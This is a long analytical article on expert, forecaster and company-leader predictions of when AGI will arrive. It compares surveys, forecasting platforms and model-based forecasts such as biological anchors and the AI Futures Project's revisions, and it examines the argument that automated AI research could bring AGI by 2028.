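AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that a random draw decides which version of a question each respondent sees, much as a drug trial assigns patients to treatments. The researchers who answered about tasks were therefore the same mix of people as those who answered about occupations, so the different questions must have produced the gap.

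It is less clear why the "every task" and "every occupation" questions produced such a large gap. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team says it doesn't know, though the differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. One plausible reason is that "every task" is abstract, so people answer by thinking about how capable AI is in general. When asked about "every occupation", they may run through actual jobs until they reach one they can't imagine a machine doing, such as surgeon or priest, and then give a date for that job.

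AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. In its "fixed-probabilities framing", people give the year by which a milestone has a stated chance of arriving. In its "fixed-years framing", they give the chance that it arrives by a stated year. Earlier rounds showed that answers depend on the framing, although a person with a settled timeline would give consistent answers under both. AI Impacts has therefore kept all the versions and reports the differences.

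Researchers do not have firm views about when AI will match people at everything, since a change of wording moves the date they give by 56 years. The exact years in the ESPAI forecasts (2042, say, as opposed to 2060 or 2098) therefore deserve little weight, but the direction of change deserves more. Since 2022 the forecasts for both questions have moved earlier twice in a row, and by more years on the occupation question, which started from a much later date.

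The wording effect may also help explain why the LEAP experts' date for AGI is eight years later than ESPAI's. LEAP's date should be earlier, because its milestone excludes physical work, which ESPAI's includes, and its experts answered 16 months later, after rapid progress. Differences between the two groups could also explain the gap. But LEAP asks panelists to imagine AI outperforming professionals "in every primarily non-physical occupation", and questions about occupations drew the late dates in ESPAI. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving LEAP panelists a version about tasks.

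### The people who don't answer

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in December 2024 did not reply. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the previous round, one reader objected that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about the risks, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

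AI Impacts has a fairly good reply on risk. Its invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", it pays people to take part, and 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, the same as for everyone. A 15% response rate is also not unusually low. The FAQ cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%.

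Most of those checks concern the risk of extinction, and a sample that is sound on that question may still be skewed on dates. Two pieces of evidence suggest that the true median date is earlier than the published one. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. On the other hand, people who find the subject silly may ignore the invitation. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who avoid the survey because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents. If that is about right, they could not shift the median very far.

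Grace writes in the FAQ that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Her main defense of the survey is that governments and companies have to act on some guess about AI, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

### Who counts as an expert

ESPAI surveys researchers who have recently published at leading venues, many of whom work on narrow technical problems and have never thought hard about AGI. Surveys that select respondents differently get different dates. In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, published in 2016, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040, two decades earlier than the median in ESPAI's 2016 survey. Respondents from groups devoted to AGI gave the earliest dates.

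The divide between companies and universities is now at least as important. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from both in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in capabilities.

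*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's economists, found an even wider gap between the company's staff and the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers said the same of their own jobs.

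Company staff have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and they use AI heavily on the kind of work it is best at. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work at an AI company. A survey can't separate these two effects. Tracking how the same people's forecasts changed after they joined would help, but none of these surveys did that.

Selection can bias a panel of academics in the other direction. It can also make researchers as a whole too optimistic, since people seldom enter a field they expect to fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the known biases of expert surveys. It also gives an example of experts disagreeing so widely that their median forecast represents few of them. In a 2025 LEAP survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous open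 problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### LEAP's date for AGI

LEAP avoids some of these difficulties by following a fixed panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the Forecasting Research Institute asks these computer scientists, economists and technologists new questions each month. Because many of the same people return, a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change of mind than a change in who answered.

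The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the AGI question. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%.

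These plain figures are approximate, because the median of a set of products is generally not the product of the medians. In a hypothetical example, one expert gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2039. A second gives 80% and 10%, and a third 40% and 25%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the three experts' own chances of AGI by 2039 are 47.5%, 8% and 10%, so their median is 10%. The error can also go the other way, and calculating the exact median would require each expert's answers.

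The institute published no figure for 2027 or 2028. If the 20% is spread evenly from the survey to 2039, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is about 4%. For that chance to reach 10%, half of the 20% would have to fall in the first two and a half years. Most of these experts therefore seem to consider AGI by the end of 2028 very unlikely, at least under LEAP's definition and its requirement that most of the panel agree.

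The experts also allowed for government intervention. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises the next wave, in which the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out such interventions.

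### How the panel changed its mind

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a repeated question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Despite its title, it does not compare two sets of AGI dates. This was the first time in LEAP's history that the Forecasting Research Institute had repeated a question. Panelists rated the impact on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans.

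The institute had 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both in summer 2025 and in spring 2026:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than that, and 11% went down by more. The shift is clearer in the level that each person thought most likely. Among experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

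So opinion moved modestly towards a larger impact over nine months in which AI improved a great deal. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. Superforecasters have moved much further since the 2022 tournament, when they gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050. The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply roughly 40% by 2047. The definitions and the people differ, so the comparison is loose, but the doubling is hard to explain without a real change of view.

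The impact ratings also seem inconsistent with the AGI dates. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, which would make it at least as important as agriculture. Yet their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference arises because the first figure is an average and the second is a product of medians. The rest could plausibly be because panelists didn't check one answer against the other, or because many think AI could transform the world without being able to do every desk job. If many do think this, a late AGI date is a poor guide to how soon these experts expect large changes.

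One of their near-term forecasts was nearly met while the survey was still open. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first report also contained a mistake that made its experts look more confident of fast progress than their answers justified. The institute had described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the moderate scenario lies between them. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

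The panelists had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

The share of votes an expert expects an option to receive can differ from the probability that it wins a majority. Suppose one expert is certain that AI progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both would answer 23%, although only the second thinks "rapid" could win a majority. An answer of 23% is consistent with any chance of a majority from zero to 46%. A higher chance would push the expected share above 23%, because "rapid" gets at least half the votes whenever it wins a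 majority.

The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

A second complaint was that the slow scenario, the lowest option on the scale, was fairly ambitious. It included household robots, for example, and a critic in the discussion of titotal's post pointed out that Metaculus members did not expect a capable general household robot until mid-2032. A panelist who expected AI to stall would have had to choose "slow" along with people who expected steady improvement. Others replied that most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025. They may well be right, but the answers still don't show how many panelists expected AI to stall.

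Neither problem affects the AGI date from the eighth wave, because the panelists gave the probability of a definite event, namely that more than half of them would agree AGI exists. Their 80% can therefore be read as a probability of 80%. The institute has also kept using the scenarios in later waves as conditions ("if progress is rapid, what happens to...?"), which doesn't require knowing how likely each one is.

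### Surveys since May 2026

LEAP's ninth and tenth waves, which ran from 19 May to 10 June and from 16 June to 7 July, produced no new AGI dates. The tenth does show that many experts expect economic growth to stay well below the explosive rates that some forecasters expect to follow AGI, even if AI becomes very advanced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert, assuming the rapid scenario had come true by 2030, expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice the recent rate. The median expert gave a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

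Researchers gave much earlier AGI dates in October, in a survey by the technology news site Cybernews. It questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results:

- 22.3% said that AGI already exists
- 24.3% expected it within two years
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years
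- 3.9% thought it impossible

Nearly half of the respondents (48 of 103) said that AGI was here or would be within two years. With so few people, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way even if they were a random sample, and they probably weren't, because the survey was online and accepted people with unreviewed papers. The definition was also much looser than LEAP's. It required a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

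The respondents completed the survey between 1 and 9 October, about a month before the report on Anthropic's progress that prompted Lifland and colleagues' November update. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

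## How platforms, specialist forecasters and company leaders have changed their dates

ESPAI has produced four sets of dates in ten years. Forecasting platforms and specialist forecasters revise theirs much more often, sometimes every few months, which makes it easier to see what changed their minds. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their AGI dates closer. They moved them further away during 2025 and closer again in 2026.

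### Metaculus since 2020

In 2020, Metaculus members thought the first general AI system was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Copies of the question stored at different times show what happened next:

| Date of reading | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 2070 | – |
| Late 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
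| 26 February 2026 | 2029 | April 2033 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The medians for February and March 2026 come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of the pages it cites.

The dip in early 2025 followed OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines spread through the AI world after those models came out. In the second half of 2025 opinion swung back, and people ended up with later dates than they'd had before reasoning models. The Metaculus figures fit that account well, with a February 2026 median three years later than in early 2025 and more than a year later than in late 2024.

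The median date then moved earlier again, by seven months in less than three weeks and by almost two more years by mid-2026. It was about five years away in early 2025, seven years away a year later, and a little over four years away by mid-2026.

Some of this movement may come from new members joining. The question had 1,437 forecasters in the late 2024 copy and about 1,900 in mid-2026, so up to a quarter of the later forecasters had not taken part in the earlier forecast. Metaculus members also have to infer how AI news bears on the question. A better coding agent, for example, only indirectly makes it more likely that AI will be able to assemble the model car. As 80,000 Hours points out, the question requires robotic skills, where progress has lagged, but doesn't require AI to carry out long projects, where progress in 2026 was fast.

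The date for "weakly general" AI has been even less stable. In the year to July 2023, members' forecast moved from October 2042 to January 2026, The Decoder reported. January 2026 passed, and by the middle of that year the median was September 2027. Between July 2023 and mid-2026, the expected wait shrank from two and a half years to a little over one.

### Samotsvety in 2022 and 2023

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong track records, co-founded by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. In September 2022, 11 members gave a combined 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). Their individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. Five of them had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI is common, before joining the team. Their combined answer was 26%.

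Eight members of Samotsvety met again on 21 January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. Samotsvety (2023) put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The members' individual median dates averaged 2041, but two late dates raised that average, and the median of the eight dates was 2038. If the probability between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly, the chance of AGI by late 2042 is about 50%, up from 32% in the group's forecast four months earlier.

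That comparison is not quite fair, because the definition had changed. The 2022 question was about AI that transforms the world as much as a cheap substitute for all human labour would. The 2023 question was about a system that passes a hostile Turing test against a very knowledgeable person with experts on call. An AI could plausibly pass that test years before it transformed the economy. But the forecasters also gave reasons for changing their minds. They had spent more time on the question and had used the latest systems a good deal. They also relied less on general rules for estimating when something unprecedented will happen, and more on thinking through AI progress year by year.

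Samotsvety warned that its track record came mostly from questions that resolved within 12 months. It also thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan, the main source of advanced AI chips.

TechBullion reports that Samotsvety updated its forecast again in January 2026, but this is almost certainly the 2023 forecast with the wrong year, because the month, the number of forecasters and the comparison with 2022 all match. Samotsvety's forecasts therefore don't show how skilled forecasters have reacted to the AI of the past three years.

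### Cotra's biological anchors

For several years the most influential forecast built from an explicit model was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covered transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it might take to train such a system. These included the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the far larger amount performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation.

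The second step multiplies three trends: how much companies will spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much less computation better algorithms need for the same result. Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the transformation.

Scott Alexander later compared the trends Cotra had projected with what happened, in a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from a single paper on an old image-recognition task.

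That error compounds. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% growth multiplies it by 243, so a forecaster who was right about everything else would still have underestimated the effective computation available by a factor of 65.

Cotra, who now works at METR, said in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). "Naively" is an important qualifier, and the remark is not a new median comparable to 2050 and 2040.

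### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, starting well before *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median changed most in 2020, when it fell from about 2050 to 2030. It was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in early 2022 and 2027 by that December. It then stayed at 2027 until January 2025, although forecasters were generally moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024.

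Lifland started with a much later date. His median in 2021 was 2060, because he assumed that people who work on AI are biased towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. By the end of 2024 it was 2032. He doesn't remember every reason for these changes, but he attributes a three-year shift in mid-2024 at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

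The revisions since *AI 2027* are below. The dates are medians unless the entry says otherwise.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | – |
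| 16 August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 16 August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | – | – |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 (whole team) | | |

The team uses AGI and TED-AI to mean the same thing, so those rows can be compared directly. All the forecasts since August have assumed no deliberate slowdown, but not all the earlier ones did, and this change may account for a little of the movement since April.

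Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, partly because gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had slowed. By August he had moved it to the end of 2029. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July, after the team corrected its timelines model and a METR study found that AI tools were slowing some experienced programmers down. On 31 December the team published a new timelines model, which gave dates three to five years later than the old one.

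Both men adjusted the model's output. Lifland's AC date was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his TED-AI date was a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the final stage before TED-AI too slow because it left out AI's ability to automate chip design and much of the rest of the economy.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought all these dates forward by about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their main evidence was METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. New models had continued a fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

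Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an AC would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings in task length. If each doubling takes four months, the change brings his forecast forward by roughly six months. By this rough estimate, a third of his 18-month revision came from a judgement about what coding automation requires.

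Kokotajlo and colleagues also cited the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after release. They added that events had been moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which would put AC in 2028. Some researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research even sooner than the team did, though the team gave this little weight.

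The August 2026 update moved the AC medians forward by about another six months. The AI Futures Project forecasters had grown uneasy about time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an AC would need, so they added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, their preferred method, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

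The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift at which AC arrives at 20. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028, but that date depends heavily on the figure used for current uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, had estimated their own uplift at 4.

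Kokotajlo's final forecast of November 2027 was earlier than the simple sum because the full model lets automation speed up later progress. He was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. Their agreement is some evidence for those dates, but he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote to its update that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already thought.

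The three forecasters still disagreed widely about how late AC might arrive. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070.

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later every forecaster on Lifland and Kokotajlo's team expected SAR in 2027. The team's August model had put the chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

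Lifland changed his mind the most. In August his median for AC alone was January 2030, and SAR is a harder milestone. He came to think SAR was likely in 2027, so he must have brought its date at least two years closer in under three months.

### Reports of a move "to 2034"

Some press reports in January 2026 said that the *AI 2027* forecasters had pushed their date back to 2034. That date was for superintelligence, AI far beyond human experts, and came from a forecast that the team replaced in April. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also implied that the results shown by default on its website were Kokotajlo's views, but those results were based on Lifland's settings.

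Observer made a different mistake in April, when it reported that the team now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those years match the January medians for AC, a coding milestone, not the later medians for AGI.

### What company leaders have said

Company leaders seldom give a median or a spread, so their forecasts have to be pieced together from remarks.

| Leader | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
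| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" |
| | August 2026 | A system he would consider AGI by the end of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | "close to powerful capabilities", in two to three years |
| | March 2025 (Anthropic) | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| | January 2026 | AGI within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Autumn 2024 | "as soon as 10 years" |
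| | January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" |
| | December 2025 | Five to ten years |
| | May 2026 | About 2030 |
| | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Before 2025 | 2025 |
| | Later | 2026 |
| | January 2026 | "by year-end" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks in 12 to 18 months |

Hassabis has followed the general pattern closely. Converted to calendar years, his forecasts moved from about 2034 to 2028–2030, back to 2030–2035, then to 2030 and finally to 2028 or 2029. His October date came before the METR report, so the report can't have prompted it.

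Anthropic's date is harder to follow because it's unclear how confident the company was. Redwood Research notes that some of Anthropic's statements use phrases like "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50%, while others sound weaker. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AGI would arrive "possibly by 2027", according to TechBullion. That is a softer claim than the one Anthropic made to the US government ten months earlier. He also said at Davos that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, which means by January 2027 at the latest.

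Altman's January 2025 statement gave no date for AGI. He did predict that AI agents would join the workforce during 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that prediction as a miss.

The same site marks Musk's prediction for 2025, AI smarter than any human, as another miss. Musk doesn't fit the other forecasters' pattern, because he moved his date later when the old one passed and has kept it about a year away or less. His Davos forecast, which he made conditional on xAI getting enough computing infrastructure, expires in less than four weeks.

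These leaders' commercial incentives are a good reason to discount their dates. But the incentives don't explain the changes in those dates very well, because they were just as strong in 2025, when Hassabis and Amodei moved their dates later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders' short-range forecasts were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other groups had expected too little progress.

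### Earlier, later, earlier again

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasters, including Metaculus as a group, who have each published at least two dates. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published an update moved their date earlier.

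There were exceptions in the first two periods. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who studies trends in AI, moved his forecast later while most others moved theirs earlier. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, was the only one of the 15 to move his forecast earlier during 2025.

FutureSearch put everyone on one chart by rounding each forecast to one of four dates and matching definitions loosely. The direction of each change is therefore more reliable than the exact years.

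These shifts back and forth look bad for forecasters. Anyone who expects next quarter's news to bring their date forward should bring it forward now, as FutureSearch says of its own forecast. Strictly, this rule applies to the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, so the median date can drift in a predictable direction even if the forecaster has made no error.

A forecaster who always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next 12 months, if it hasn't arrived already, will always have a median about six and a half years away. Each year without AGI moves that median back by a year, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about how hard AGI is. This effect probably explains some, but not most, of the shift to later dates in 2025. Kokotajlo's median, for example, moved back by about two and a half years in nine months.

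The 15 moves in the same direction are also weaker evidence than 15 independent forecasts would be, because these people read the same METR charts and talk to each other. When one of them changes his mind, others are likely to follow, whether or not he's right. Kokotajlo, for example, moved to the end of 2029 around the time of a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and a year later he set his uplift doubling time partly by deferring to Greenblatt and Lifland.

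The forecasters were nonetheless reacting to real developments. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, the gains seemed less useful in practice during 2025, and coding agents improved quickly from the start of 2026. Forecasters who give a lot of weight to the most recent trend will move their dates earlier or later as that trend changes.

### Since 5 November 2026

The METR report led some experts to expect self-improving AI sooner, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate was a doubling, though the low end of its range for the total speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, matches the top of Greenblatt's.

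Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said, speaking for himself, that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised his views, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Mowshowitz changed his own dates only slightly. He thought the companies had been saying much the same for months, and that anyone who needed METR to confirm it should have revised their views earlier. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

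This is a small circle, and Mother Jones points out that Cotra and Christiano are married. It also points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report everyone was reacting to. It adds that even in this community, most people still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

It is unclear whether larger crowds have changed their dates as the specialists did after the METR report. The Metaculus median of November 2030 dates from before the report, as do the available prices from prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In early 2026, according to TechBullion, the price was 9% for AGI by 2027 on Polymarket and 40% for OpenAI achieving it by 2030 on Kalshi. Those prices also predate the summer forecasts, and the TechBullion article is not a careful source, since it gives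 ESPAI's 2047 date as 2040.

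## The case that AGI could arrive by the end of 2028

The forecasters who moved their dates furthest in November 2026 already expected AI to take over AI research. METR's report persuaded them that it was happening sooner than they had thought. Their case for AGI by the end of 2028 has five steps:

1. AI takes over the coding at AI companies.
2. It acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing.
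3. Research speeds up.
4. Faster research yields better AI researchers, which speed it up again.
5. General ability follows soon after, because a company can set its AI researchers to work on whatever AI still does badly.

So far, people have observed only parts of the first and third steps. METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, but human researchers remain in control and use the models mostly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The rest is forecast: fully automated coding, AI with a top researcher's taste, a feedback loop that keeps accelerating, and the jump to other professions.

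### Coding and research taste

Lifland recalled on AXRP that when work on *AI 2027* began, Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. On that view, companies mainly had to train them to keep going.

Anthropic's staff saw quick progress on this in spring 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an internal survey of 18 researchers at the company. One thought that a preview of its Mythos model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. None thought that Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, could do this. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the researchers.

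Benchmarks may exaggerate how close AI is to taking over real coding jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks for them than METR's benchmark suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied.

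METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, but Naam has little or no data from the company, which hasn't published comparable figures. The November forecasts also depend more on the speed of research than on the length of tasks. But if Anthropic's models have the same trouble with messy work, its engineers will be needed for longer than these forecasts assume.

Automating the coding would not be enough, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. When chips are scarce, progress depends on choosing the right experiments. In August, the AI Futures forecasters all estimated that a top researcher's taste in experiments is worth roughly four times a median researcher's.

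Some early evidence suggests that models are acquiring research taste. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at it on tasks with checkable answers. However, many research decisions can't be checked for months. One commenter on Todd's post compared the problem to that of a junior programmer who can add a major feature in a few weeks but can't necessarily plan a project that takes years.

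Christiano answers that something similar has already happened in mathematics. In his view, AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but AI companies are also investing heavily in automating it. Mathematics is still easier to automate, since a computer can check a finished proof without running experiments.

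### The feedback loop

When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor than their productivity, because they still share the same chips. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic thought that even a fourfold rise would less than double the pace.

Both estimates fit a rule in which the pace of progress equals labour productivity raised to the power of about 0.39. By that rule, AI would have to make researchers about four times as productive to speed up progress 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues draw from METR's report. They therefore consider a 1.7-fold acceleration much more important than a 1.7-fold gain in productivity.

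Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the rule, a 12-fold productivity gain corresponds to a 2.6-fold acceleration, which is above METR's central estimate but within its range. Either these employees overestimate how much AI helps them, as programmers did in an earlier METR study, or computing power limits progress more than the rule implies.

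The fourth step matters most for the date and is the hardest to test. If AI speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work. But discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the balance between these two effects, as a simple model shows. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to the efficiency of AI software, and the software's first doubling in efficiency takes six months. If each doubling of cumulative research effort yields 1.5 doublings of efficiency, the next two doublings of efficiency take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If it yields only 0.7 of a doubling, they take 8 and 11 months, and progress keeps slowing.

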